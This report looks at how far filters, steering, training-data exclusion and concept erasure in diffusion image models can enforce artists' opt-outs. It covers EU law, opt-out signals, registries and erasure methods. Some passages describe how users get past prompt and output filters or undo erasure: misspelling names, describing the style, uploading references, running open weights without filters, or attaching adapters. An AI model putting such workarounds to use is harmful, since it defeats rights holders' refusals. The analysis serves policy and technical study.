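# Can Inference-Time Controls Enforce Artist and Rights-Holder Opt-Outs in Generative Models?

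## What an opt-out asks for and where a control can act

Generative AI models produce pictures, text, music or video after training on very large collections of existing works, many of them under copyright. An opt-out is a rights holder's statement that AI developers may not use a work. Developers can respond by leaving the work out of the training data, editing the model after training, or restricting what the model produces when people use it. Using a trained model is called "inference", so a restriction that applies at that stage and leaves the model unchanged is an inference-time control. Examples include a filter that refuses requests for a picture "in the style of" a named artist and a check that withholds a finished picture if it looks too much like an existing one.

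These controls are appealing largely because they can be applied after a model has been trained. In a hypothetical case, a living illustrator of children's books posts her pictures on her own website. In March, a company releases an image model trained on many millions of pictures, including several hundred of hers. In June, she notices strangers making pictures that look like hers and adds an opt-out notice to her site. The company can leave her work out of its next model, but the March model is already in use, so the company can only address her opt-out there by changing the trained model or adding controls around it.

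Such a notice has legal effect in the European Union. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use in an appropriate manner, such as a machine-readable notice for work posted online.

Once a rights holder has opted out, a developer who still wants to use the work needs their authorisation, as the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) explains in *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025). EUIPO also compared the existing tools for stating an opt-out and concluded that they only inform developers. Enforcement therefore depends on what the developer does.

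### Three requests under one word

People use "opt-out" for at least three different requests, and the illustrator may well want all of them.

- The training request: do not train on my work. This is the one that Article 4 addresses. Its text, which the web-standards body W3C reprints, covers "reproductions and extractions", in other words copies, and contains no rule on what a trained model may later produce.
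- The output request: do not produce my work, or anything in my style. Here it makes no difference whose pictures went into the model.
- The retrieval request: do not fetch my work to answer a user's question. Many AI services search the web or a database while they handle a request, and pass what they find to the model along with the user's words. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. If a user asks for a birthday card like the ones on the illustrator's website, a service with web access could download one on the spot, even if its model never trained on her work. The law firm CMS describes the legal position of such copying as uncertain.

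A developer can grant one of these requests without granting the others. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues this for the training and output requests. A company could block every picture that resembles the illustrator's while her work continues to shape the model. It could also exclude every picture she ever posted and still have a model that draws like her, because the training data contain fan art, snapshots of her book covers and the work of people she influenced. The paper's example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained without unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse. He appeared in its training data only in personal photographs, but the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produced a likeness.

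The requests can also conflict. An output filter has to recognise what it blocks, so someone has to build it from examples. Bogen and colleagues point out that a system able to withhold Spiderman probably needs to contain information about Spiderman. If the illustrator refuses all machine analysis of her pictures, she may also rule out the filter that would block imitations of them.

*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft internet standard on which the working group has not yet reached consensus, defines a training category that covers only models that generate content. A filter generates nothing, so the category does not cover training one. A blanket reservation against text and data mining may be less permissive. The draft's only other category is search, so the illustrator has no label for making the output request.

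### A work, a character and a style

The output request is vague until the illustrator specifies whether she wants to keep a work, a character or her style out of other people's pictures. Suppose one of her book covers shows a badger in a yellow raincoat crossing a bridge. The cover is a work. The badger is a character, recognisable even in scenes she never drew. Her style is what the cover shares with everything else she has made, such as loose ink outlines, washed-out greens and animals with very small feet.

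Copyright generally protects the cover, and the badger if it is distinctive enough, but not the outlines and the greens as such. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (2024) gives two reasons for this limit: copyright covers expression, not ideas, and an artist's style usually cannot be separated from the particular works in which it appears.

The line between style and protected expression is not always clear. A request for something "in the style of" the illustrator can return a picture that copies protected parts of her cover, which may give her an ordinary infringement claim. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, whom the U.S. Copyright Office cites, argues that some of what people call style is copyrightable some of the time. Laws on unfair competition or on the commercial use of a person's identity may also help her. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence,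 Part 3* (2025), which covers training, the Office accepts that imitation of style can damage an artist's market even when the output is not substantially similar to any one work.

Still, a control that suppresses a style can go further than copyright law requires, and some developers have chosen to do so. OpenAI designed DALL·E 3, an image generator from 2023, to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, and Microsoft let living artists ask for limits on images associated with their names. Such policies also restrict other people. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, both told the Copyright Office that later creators need to be free to build on existing styles. A filter strict enough to catch every picture with loose outlines and pale greens will also catch pictures that resemble other illustrators' work, including that of people who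 drew that way before she did.

Works, characters and styles also differ in how well software can recognise them. A program can compare a new picture with the bridge cover almost detail by detail. To detect the badger, it has to recognise him from behind, in a boat, or without the raincoat. Bogen and colleagues warn that a technique which suppresses outputs resembling one image of Mickey Mouse may miss those resembling another, and that no similarity measure can determine what a court would find "substantially similar". Style is harder still to recognise, since even human experts would struggle to say where the illustrator's style stops.

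### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most leading text-to-image systems are diffusion models, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026). A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it a little at a time until a picture is left.

It learns to do this in training. The developer takes a captioned picture, adds a known amount of random noise, and has a neural network predict how to remove it. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights to make the next prediction more accurate. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. They begin as random values. After many millions of corrections, on pictures with anything from a light grain to pure static, the network can remove noise from images it was not trained on. The weights do not contain the illustrator's pictures as files that someone could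 find and delete, although models sometimes memorise a training picture closely enough to reproduce it.

To make a new picture, the system runs the process from the noisy end, as *Evolvable Conditional Diffusion* (2025) describes:

1. A separate network, the text encoder, converts the user's prompt into numbers.
2. The system fills a canvas with random noise.
3. The diffusion network, given the canvas and the encoded prompt, predicts which part of the canvas is noise, and the system subtracts some of it.
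4. The system repeats step 3 many times. Zeng and colleagues used 250 steps in their controlled experiments.

The prompt influences every one of those steps, through a calculation that goes by the name of classifier-free guidance. The network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without. *How Much To Guide* (2025) gives the rule for combining them, which in words is:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + *w* × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

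The difference in brackets is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture, and the guidance weight, *w*, sets the strength of that pull. At *w* = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at *w* = 1 the result is the prediction with the prompt. Developers routinely use higher values, which exaggerate the pull. Zeng and colleagues, for example, set *w* to 12. If a prompt contains the illustrator's name, and the training captions linked that name to her pictures, each step moves the canvas some way towards her style.

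Training can continue after release. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and it changes the model's weights. An adapter takes fewer resources to train. It leaves those weights unchanged and adds a small correction on top. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If one layer of a network is a table of 3,000 by 3,000 weights, full fine-tuning may alter all nine million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 builds its correction by multiplying a 3,000 by 8 table by an 8 by 3,000 table. Together these hold 48,000 numbers, about half of one percent as many.

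The result is a small file that people can post and download. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that a small set of pictures is enough to make one. It cites a study of CivitAI, a site for sharing models and adapters, which examined 221,304 items and flagged 33,804 of them, about 15%, as targeting real individuals. That count does not measure how many adapters copy an artist's style, but the technique is the same. A fan with a folder of the illustrator's pictures could make an adapter for her style.

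### Where a control can act

A developer can intervene at five points between the illustrator's website and a stranger's screen. In order, they are:

1. Data. The developer removes opted-out works before training begins. This is training-data exclusion, and for the illustrator it only helps with models that the company trains after June.
2. Weights. The developer edits the trained model so that it stops producing a named style, object or person. Researchers call this concept erasure.
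3. Prompt. A prompt filter checks the request before the model receives it, and refuses or rewrites it. The illustrator's name might come out as "soft ink and watercolour".
4. Generation. Steering changes the guidance calculation, or the network's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a prediction), so that each step moves away from the style. The simplest version is a negative prompt: the system puts a description of the unwanted style where the formula above has no prompt, and the difference in brackets then points away from it.
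5. Output. An output filter examines the finished picture and decides whether the user receives it.

Prompt filters, steering and output filters are the inference-time controls. A company that already has them in place could apply them to the illustrator soon after her notice arrives, without a new training run. It could also switch them off just as quickly, and she might not find out. None of the five controls satisfies the retrieval request, which needs a rule elsewhere in the service against downloading from her site.

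### Who the control has to stop

Filters are part of the software around a model, so whether they stay in place depends on who runs that software. With a hosted model, users send requests to the provider's service and get results back, and the provider's controls stay in place. OpenAI and Anthropic distribute their main models this way. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and change them. The U.S. Copyright Office lists Meta, Microsoft and Google among the companies that have released such models, and reported in May 2025 that people had downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3, a language model, more than six million times in a month.

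Three kinds of user differ greatly in how hard they try to get past a control. An ordinary user types a request and, if it is refused, asks for something else. Someone who requests "a badger in a raincoat, watercolour, for a nursery wall" could receive the illustrator's badger without wanting to copy her or even having heard of her, and the Copyright Office notes that users sometimes get past guardrails unintentionally.

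A determined user of a hosted model who wants a particular artist's style might misspell her name, describe her outlines and colours without naming her, upload one of her pictures as a reference, or try fifty times. But every attempt passes through the provider's servers, where the filters run again and the provider can keep a record or close the account.

A person who has the weights does not need such tricks. The prompt and output filters are separate programs, and this person can run the model without them or without steering. Only training-data exclusion and concept erasure remain in effect in the downloaded model, because they shaped its weights. Even then, the person can work against them by fine-tuning the model or attaching an adapter trained on the illustrator's pictures.

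One model can have all three kinds of user at once, because a company may run a filtered service and also publish the same weights for download. In the illustrator's case, the company can add controls in June that apply to every user only if it kept the model on its own servers in March. If it published the weights then, it can't change the copies on other people's computers.

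## Keeping opted-out works out of the training data

Training-data exclusion is the most direct way to meet the training request, and it takes four steps. The illustrator controls only the first, which is to state her opt-out in a form that software can read. A crawler, the program that collects pages and pictures from the web, then reads the opt-out. The developer works out which of the collected pictures it applies to and drops them before training starts.

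### Stating the opt-out

An artist's simplest opt-out is a sentence on her website, but that may not be legally sufficient. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that published a dataset of over 5.85 billion captioned images for AI training. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a stock agency whose website prohibited scraping. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg found for LAION. The court held that an opt-out in ordinary language did not count as machine-readable in 2021, when LAION used the photograph, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

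Courts elsewhere have not agreed on the test. González Otero, in *AI and copyright*, contrasts a Danish ruling that accepted text in a public web policy with a Dutch one that asked whether software could detect and process the notice in practice. The illustrator is safer with a signal made for machines, and she has plenty to choose from. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, recommends thirteen techniques. These are the main kinds:

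| Signal | Where it goes | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | One file at the root of her website | A list of crawlers by name, with the parts of the site each should stay out of |
| TDMRep | A file on her website, or a tag in each page | A reservation of text and data mining rights, with an optional link to her terms |
| IPTC Data Mining field | Inside each image file | A value stating whether she permits data mining |
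| CAWG assertion | Inside each image file, in a signed record of its origin | Separate permissions or refusals for mining and for AI training |
| Registry entry | A central database | A record of the work and of her opt-out |

Most publishers that opt out use robots.txt, but many publishers use nothing. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* checked about 500 publishers' sites and found that 38.1% blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, while 50.9% blocked none of the 63 AI crawlers on its list. Only nine sites had a site-wide TDMRep file. Because robots.txt names crawlers one by one, publishers can easily miss some. Of the sites that blocked GPTBot, 14% did not block Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and only 12.6% of all sites blocked img2dataset, an open-source scraper. An illustrator working alone is unlikely to keep a more complete list than a publisher.

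The signals also differ in what they let her refuse. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, began work on the draft vocabulary mentioned earlier in January 2025 and aimed to finish by August. Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, explains why it missed that deadline. Publishers wanted categories for the use of their content as input to a deployed model, for instance to write summaries. AI developers opposed these categories, and some public-interest participants feared that they would give website owners more control than copyright does. The group's chairs eventually cut the draft to its present two categories.

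Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other people's websites, did not wait and published its own extension to robots.txt in September 2025, with the signals "search", "ai-input" and "ai-train". The "ai-input" signal comes closest to the illustrator's retrieval request. All three concern what a machine does with a file it has collected, so she still can't use them to refuse pictures that merely look like hers.

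### From the crawler to the training set

A crawler can ignore robots.txt, because the file only gives instructions and cannot block access. IPTC's *Generative AI Opt Out Best Practices* (2025) therefore also recommends firewalls that block AI crawlers. According to a workshop report from the Internet Architecture Board, AI crawlers differ considerably in how they treat robots.txt.

In the EU, developers have less freedom to choose. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with opt-outs. Companies that signed the accompanying voluntary Code of Practice also promised to use crawlers that follow robots.txt. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) adds that its AI Office supervises compliance with the legal duty by all providers, including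 those that did not sign the code.

Even a crawler that obeys every instruction will find copies on other sites. If the illustrator blocks all AI crawlers from her site, her bridge cover is still on her publisher's site, in online bookshops and on the blog of a parent who liked the book, where her robots.txt file has no effect. González Otero points out that robots.txt doesn't help a creator who has no website and sends work out by email or file-sharing.

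A signal inside the image file should travel with each copy, but websites often strip such metadata when someone uploads a picture. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, raises this objection in *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), and Open Future, a think tank that works on machine-readable opt-outs, concedes it in *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026). If the parent photographed the book on a kitchen table, the picture never carried her metadata.

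The developer may also not have crawled the web itself. Many developers start from datasets that others collected, such as LAION's, and the collector may have had different rights. According to heise online's *AI Training*, the Hamburg court held that rights holders cannot opt out of the separate exception for scientific research. A research organisation could therefore copy the illustrator's pictures despite her notice. The Code of Practice specifies that copyright law, including opt-outs, still applies when a signatory trains on material that third parties scraped. To comply, the signatory has to find out which pictures in the collection carry an opt-out, perhaps years after someone copied them from their original sites.

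Fingerprinting is the most promising answer to that matching problem. A content fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the picture itself, so nobody can strip it out the way they strip metadata. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes how a registry would use one:

1. The illustrator's software computes a fingerprint for the bridge cover.
2. She enters it in the registry with her opt-out.
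3. A developer computes the fingerprint of every picture it has collected.
4. It looks each one up and drops the pictures that match an opt-out.

The match should survive a new file name, compression, cropping and small edits. If she changed her mind, she could update the opt-out for every copy by editing a single record. Matching would not catch a fan's own drawing of the badger, because it is a different picture with a different fingerprint.

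In July 2026, a study for the Commission found an EU-wide registry of this kind technically feasible. It proposed starting with a pilot of a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). For the fingerprints, the study recommended an existing international standard, the International Standard Content Code.

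Bitkom considers that standard outdated and prone to confusing different works. Even if the lookup failed for only one picture in a thousand, it would make nearly six million errors on a dataset the size of LAION's. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* notes that the registry would not rule on who owns a work, so it would need some other way to deal with people who register pictures that aren't theirs. STM, a publishers' association, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive to build and run and would not settle whether AI companies comply.

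A registry can also fail by shutting down. The start-up Spawning ran an earlier Do Not Train registry that, according to Open Future, received several million entries. Keller reports that Spawning apparently ceased operations in summer 2025. The registry is no longer accessible, so a developer that wanted to honour those opt-outs would have nowhere to look them up.

### The Commission's search for an agreed list

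Many opt-out signals are in use, and the Code of Practice partly settles which ones developers must read. Signatories must comply with robots.txt and with any suitable protocol that an international or European standards organisation has adopted. They must also comply with protocols that are technically up to date, widely adopted by rights holders and generally agreed in a process that the EU facilitates.

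The Commission opened that process on 1 December 2025 with a consultation on seven candidates, which closed on 23 January 2026. Two workshops and then a final list were to follow. Keller argues that the candidates were out of date from the start, because the Commission took them from EUIPO's May 2025 study. Two of them, the Do Not Train registry and another Spawning tool called ai.txt, no longer existed. Two more, JPEG Trust and the Open Rights Data Exchange, did not work as opt-out mechanisms. Cloudflare's signals and a rival licensing protocol, RSL, had appeared too late to be included. That left TDMRep, the CAWG assertion and TDM.ai, a fingerprint-based protocol not yet in public use.

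The first workshop took place on 2 June 2026. Boniface de Champris, writing for the technology trade association CCIA in *Copyright & AI* (2026), reports that participants disagreed across the board and that the Commission delayed the second workshop as a result. In a 2026 reply to Parliament, the Commission described the process as still under way. On 19 October, Creative Commons complained in *Key Issues* (2026) that there was still no agreed standard and that AI developers did not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. By then the Commission had also opened a wider consultation on copyright, with a deadline of 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

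The technology industry objects to all seven candidates. Bitkom puts use of TDMRep below 3% and counts fewer than fifty images signed with the opt-out assertion. It adds that TDMRep's blanket refusal can contradict a more detailed robots.txt file on the same site. It also says that a signature inside an image identifies the signer but doesn't prove that the signer owns the image. De Champris argues that mandatory support for such protocols would raise costs and fragment the web. He complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, and wants it to leave this to international bodies such as the IETF.

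Bitkom's uptake figure is believable, since IPTC's count of nine sites in about 500 is less than 2%. But low uptake is a weaker argument than it looks, because rights holders gain little by installing a signal that no developer has promised to read, and under this part of the Code developers need not promise to read it until rights holders have widely installed it. Work on the industry's preferred alternative, the IETF's vocabulary, had stalled, partly because AI developers and publishers disagreed about what it should cover.

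CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, wants the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata without further delay, alongside robots.txt, TDMRep and signed provenance records. It says this metadata has carried rights information with images for more than 20 years and is deeply embedded in news, photography and image licensing. Recognition would achieve less where the metadata has been stripped from files, but developers should not ignore it where it survives, since they already open those files to prepare them for training.

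Some creators reject the whole arrangement because it makes them responsible for opting out. When the UK government proposed a similar exception with an opt-out, most respondents to its consultation rejected it, according to its *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*. Pinsent Masons adds that respondents thought individuals and small firms would find it impossible to opt out across many platforms and copies. The government has since shelved the plan.

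In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) favours the EU's opt-out if the signals are standardised. But he argues that training is not necessarily the most effective stage to protect rights holders, because copyright still applies to what a model produces. That protection would rarely help the illustrator against new pictures that only share her style.

### When the opt-out comes too late

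Even a perfect opt-out signal would not help the illustrator with the March model, because the developer had no opt-out to read when it collected her pictures. To exclude her work completely, the developer would have to remove her pictures from the dataset and retrain the model from scratch.

*Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely used open-weight image model from 2022, at 150,000 hours on an A100, a graphics processor built for data centres. Retraining it on 256 of those processors, running day and night, would take more than three weeks. That would remove a few hundred pictures out of many millions, and other artists would opt out before it finished. It is far more practical to collect opt-outs and apply them all to the next model, but the illustrator then has to wait while people go on using the old one.

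A developer can avoid much of this by training only on works it has permission to use. CommonCanvas, the model from the Mickey Mouse example, trained on about 30 million images under Creative Commons licences. Ren and colleagues list its training at 73,800 hours, about half of Stable Diffusion's. They also compared the two models' image quality on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, using FID, a score that measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones. Lower scores are better. CommonCanvas scored 8.23 and Stable Diffusion 12.54, so on that test, at least, using only openly licensed images did not reduce quality.

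Licensed data removes the need to search for opt-outs that someone might have missed, though it did not stop CommonCanvas from drawing Mickey Mouse.

### A model trained on almost no art

Ren and colleagues went much further and excluded nearly all art from the training data, to find out whether a model needs to see paintings before it can learn an artist's style. They began with a large collection of photographs and removed any whose caption contained a word such as "painting", "sketch" or "tapestry". They then used a program that compares images with text to remove pictures that matched a list of art terms too closely. This left 9.11 million photographs.

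One of the researchers checked 10,000 of the dataset's images by hand and found some art in 71 of them (0.71%). More than half of the 71 showed sculptures, and most of the rest showed logos or installations. Three showed drawings and none showed a painting. If that sample is typical, the full dataset still contains around 65,000 images with some art, including a few thousand drawings. By comparison, the researchers estimate that 32.9% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training images, more than 191 million, contain artwork.

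The researchers trained a new model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, on the photographs. Its design follows Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they replaced the text encoder with one that had learned from text alone. The original encoder had learned from pictures and captions together, so it might already associate "Van Gogh" with a certain look.

To check Blank Canvas for leftover knowledge of art, the researchers tried textual inversion on paintings by Van Gogh. This technique leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for a new "word", a set of numbers that stands in for part of a prompt, to make the model produce the wanted style. It worked on Stable Diffusion but failed on Blank Canvas. The test covered only one artist and was judged by eye, but it suggests that Blank Canvas had no hidden Van Gogh style for a prompt to bring out.

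Then they taught it. They chose 17 artists with distinct styles and, for each, selected between 9 and 50 paintings, about 22 on average. On each set they trained a LoRA adapter, the kind of small add-on described earlier. Training minimised a combined error:

total error = style error + 50 × content error

To compute the style error, the researchers had the model remove noise from one of the paintings, given a caption that ended with an invented name for the style. For the content error, they gave it the same noisy painting without the invented name in the caption, and penalized the adapter for changing what the original model would have predicted. The content error ties the style to its name, so that ordinary prompts still produce photographs. In a related test on restyling existing images, the style similarity score fell from 0.29 to 0.14 when the researchers left out the content error.

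That score, CSD, comes from the Contrastive Style Descriptor, a model trained to compare images, and a higher number means that two pictures are closer in style. The researchers generated pictures from 500 prompts and compared them with each artist's real paintings. Blank Canvas with an adapter averaged 0.34. Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the artist's name, averaged 0.22, although it followed the content of the prompt slightly more closely. Human judges also saw three real works by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures matched them better, and 76.2% preferred Blank Canvas with its adapter.

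In this comparison, Blank Canvas had an average of 22 paintings to learn each style from, while Stable Diffusion had only a name, so the result does not show that a model is better off without art. When both models received adapters for restyling existing images, the judges rated them about equal. The adapter therefore made up for the missing art, which is still striking for a model that had otherwise seen almost no art.

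Keeping art out of the training data did limit StyleAligned, a method that applies the style of a reference picture while the model generates a new one, without training an adapter. StyleAligned scored 0.47 on Stable Diffusion, the highest of these results, but only 0.22 on Blank Canvas. Judges who compared StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion with the Blank Canvas adapter chose the adapter only 31.5% of the time. A model can't imitate a style from an example without further training unless it has already been trained on a lot of art.

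The adapter needed little training data. Alan Kenny, a living painter, gave permission for one to be trained on 11 of his works, and the researchers interviewed him about the results. He found the compositions weak but recognised his own style, including the way he grades colour across a landscape. He said that if the pictures appeared online, people who knew his work would text him about them: "They would spot it, and I spot it." He called the experience "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time."

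Ordinary exclusion is much milder than this experiment. A developer that honours the illustrator's opt-out removes her pictures but keeps millions by other artists, so its model is closer to Stable Diffusion than to Blank Canvas. Her name will probably have less effect in a prompt, since fewer captions connect it with pictures like hers. But a user who uploads one of her pictures as a reference may still get a good imitation, because the model has learned general drawing skills from other artists' work.

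If all four steps succeed, the developer does not use the illustrator's work, as she asked in her training request. But anyone who has the weights and a couple of dozen of her pictures can still easily train an adapter to learn her style. To do so, they will have to copy her work on their own computer, which is the copying she refused to allow the developer.

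## Erasing a style from the model's weights

For the March model, the developer can still use concept erasure, which edits the weights so that the illustrator's name no longer produces her style. This takes minutes on one graphics processor, while retraining takes weeks on hundreds. Erasure addresses only her request about outputs, because the network keeps whatever else it learned from her pictures. Researchers have also found several ways to restore an erased style.

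### Retraining the model against its own guidance

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs the artist's name but none of the artist's pictures. The developer makes a copy of the model to retrain and keeps the original frozen. One training step goes like this:

1. The copy starts a picture from the artist's name and stops partway, while the canvas is still noisy.
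2. The original predicts the noise on that canvas twice, once with the name as the prompt and once with no prompt.
3. The developer combines the two predictions into a target that points away from the style.
4. An algorithm adjusts the copy's weights so that its prediction for the name moves closer to the target.

The target is:

ε(*x*, *c*, *t*) = ε₀(*x*, *t*) − *η* × [ε₀(*x*, *c*, *t*) − ε₀(*x*, *t*)]

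In this formula, *x* is the noisy canvas, *t* is the current step and *c* is the artist's name. ε₀ is the original model's noise prediction, and ε is the prediction the copy learns to make. The bracket contains the same difference as the guidance formula, but ESD subtracts it instead of adding it. After 1,000 training steps, typing the name pushes the picture away from the artist's style.

The number *η* (eta) sets the strength of the push. Raising it erases more of the target but also makes the model worse at drawing other things. When the researchers erased nudity with *η* = 1, they removed 83% of it, and a classifier's accuracy on the model's pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7%. With *η* = 10, they removed 92%, but accuracy fell by 34%.

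The result also depends on which weights the developer retrains. The prompt enters the network through its cross-attention layers. When the researchers retrained all the other layers to erase Van Gogh, some of his traits also vanished from pictures in other artists' styles. Retraining only the cross-attention layers mostly confined the change to prompts with his name, so they used that version to erase artists' styles. But a user who describes swirling brushstrokes without naming him largely avoids the edit.

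The study tested this version on four modern artists and one manga series. Thirteen people saw five real works by an artist and a sixth picture, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Other genuine works by the artist averaged 3.85. The unedited model's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for real works by a similar human artist. ESD lowered the imitations' rating to 1.12, while putting the artist's name in a negative prompt lowered it only to 2.22. This is a strong result for a small study, but the prompts named the artist, which is the case the edit was built for.

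### Solving for the edit directly

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training run with a calculation that takes less than a minute. Their method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), also changes only cross-attention layers. Each of these layers takes the encoded name, a list of numbers, and multiplies it by two tables of weights. One table produces "keys", which determine where on the canvas the name has an effect. The other produces "values", which determine what it adds there. For each table, UCE finds the replacement *W* that makes this total as small as possible:

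Σ over *E* of ‖*W c* − *W*₀ *g*‖² + Σ over *P* of ‖*W p* − *W*₀ *p*‖²

*W*₀ is the original table. *E* is the list of artists to erase, *c* is the encoded name of one of them, and *g* is the encoding of a replacement word such as "art". *P* is the list of artists to preserve, and *p* is the encoded name of one of them. Σ means "add up", and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers.

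The sum over *E* is small if the new table treats each erased name the way the old one treated "art". The sum over *P* is small if the new table treats each preserved name as before. Ordinary algebra then gives the best table without any trial and error:

*W* = (Σ over *E* of *W*₀ *g c*ᵀ + Σ over *P* of *W*₀ *p p*ᵀ) × (Σ over *E* of *c c*ᵀ + Σ over *P* of *p p*ᵀ)⁻¹

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so *g c*ᵀ is a table linking a name to its new output. The ⁻¹ is the matrix version of division, and it corrects for names whose encodings overlap. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which extends UCE, includes in the total a third term that helps preserve other concepts and guarantees that this division is possible.

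The calculation also shows how an edit can harm other artists. Multiplying a mixture by a table is the same as multiplying each part separately and adding the results. Suppose another illustrator's encoded name equals 0.6 times the erased name plus 0.8 times something the edit leaves alone. The new table turns the 0.6 part into "art" and keeps only the rest. Any name that overlaps with an erased one therefore shifts too. If the developer puts that name on the preserve list, the result is still a compromise between the two sums.

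### More names, and more than a name

Later methods combine the two approaches. MACE (2024) trains a separate LoRA adapter to erase each concept, then merges up to 100 of them into the model with a UCE-style calculation. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that the separate training runs take a lot of computation and that MACE does not work on autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. *SPEED* (2025) restricts the edit to changes that should not affect the concepts being preserved. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports that erasing a single concept on one workstation graphics processor took about 15 minutes with ESD, three with MACE and under one with SPEED.

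But opt-outs arrive one at a time, and erasing concepts one after another can ruin a model's image quality. In *HyperErase*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used ESD to erase 14 concepts in sequence, including styles, objects and nudity. FID, an image-quality score where lower is better, rose from 17.8 to between 171 and 199. When they erased all 14 together, it rose only to 22.6.

Their own method trains a second network that reads each prompt and produces a small adapter for it. When trained on all 14 concepts together, it removed about as much nudity as ESD did on its own, without lowering image quality. But when they trained it on nudity first and the other concepts afterwards, it completely lost the ability to remove nudity. A developer would do better to keep the original weights and erase the whole list from them again whenever a new opt-out arrives, which is easy with a method as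 fast as UCE.

These methods usually identify the target by its name, but people can ask for the same thing in many ways. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, therefore trained on varied prompts. To erase an actor, they paired the actor's name with everyday actions and taught the model to treat a prompt for the actor waving, for example, as if it said "a man waving". With ten celebrities, this cut the remaining likeness after ESD from 11.8% to 5.5%, as scored by another AI model.

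They also tried it on Kelly McKernan, a living painter and one of the artists who sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in 2023. They added varied prompts to five existing methods (UCE, ESD and the newer AP, AGE and ACE) and checked the effect on 24 other artists. The table gives LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look, with 0 meaning identical. An effective edit should score high for McKernan and low for the others.

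| Method | McKernan, name only | McKernan, varied prompts | 24 other artists, name only | 24 other artists, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| ESD | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| AP | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| AGE | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| ACE | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Varied prompts reduced the effect on the other artists with every method, but they hardly improved the erasure of McKernan's style, and with ACE they weakened it. The effect on the 24 artists nobody had asked to erase is more worrying. With ordinary ESD, their pictures changed by 0.54 on LPIPS, compared with 0.64 for McKernan's. Some of that change is probably harmless, since LPIPS also rises when a tree moves to the other side of the picture, but it is still a large side effect of erasing one person's style.

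Pham and colleagues acknowledge limits to their test. One of their training prompts asked for a fox with a bushy tail in McKernan's style, but McKernan never painted one, so the model may have produced little of the style for the training to remove. They also warn that a common automatic score, which compares a picture with its prompt, can rate erasure as more successful when a picture keeps the style but gets the subject wrong than when it loses the style. They suggest that people may sometimes be needed to judge style.

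Other methods from 2026 look beyond the prompt or edit a different part of the system:

- Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, blend the encodings of many phrasings in random proportions and add reference pictures, so that the training covers the space between the phrasings as well.
- Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, leave the image network alone and retrain the first block of the text encoder, so that "Van Gogh" comes out encoded as something like "painting". The edited encoder also works in Flux, a newer image model, without further training. Anyone who has the original encoder could presumably swap it back in.
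- Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, train on pairs of pictures, one in the target style and one showing the same scene realistically. They apply the lesson with and without a prompt, because editing only the response to a name can leave the ability to paint in the style intact.

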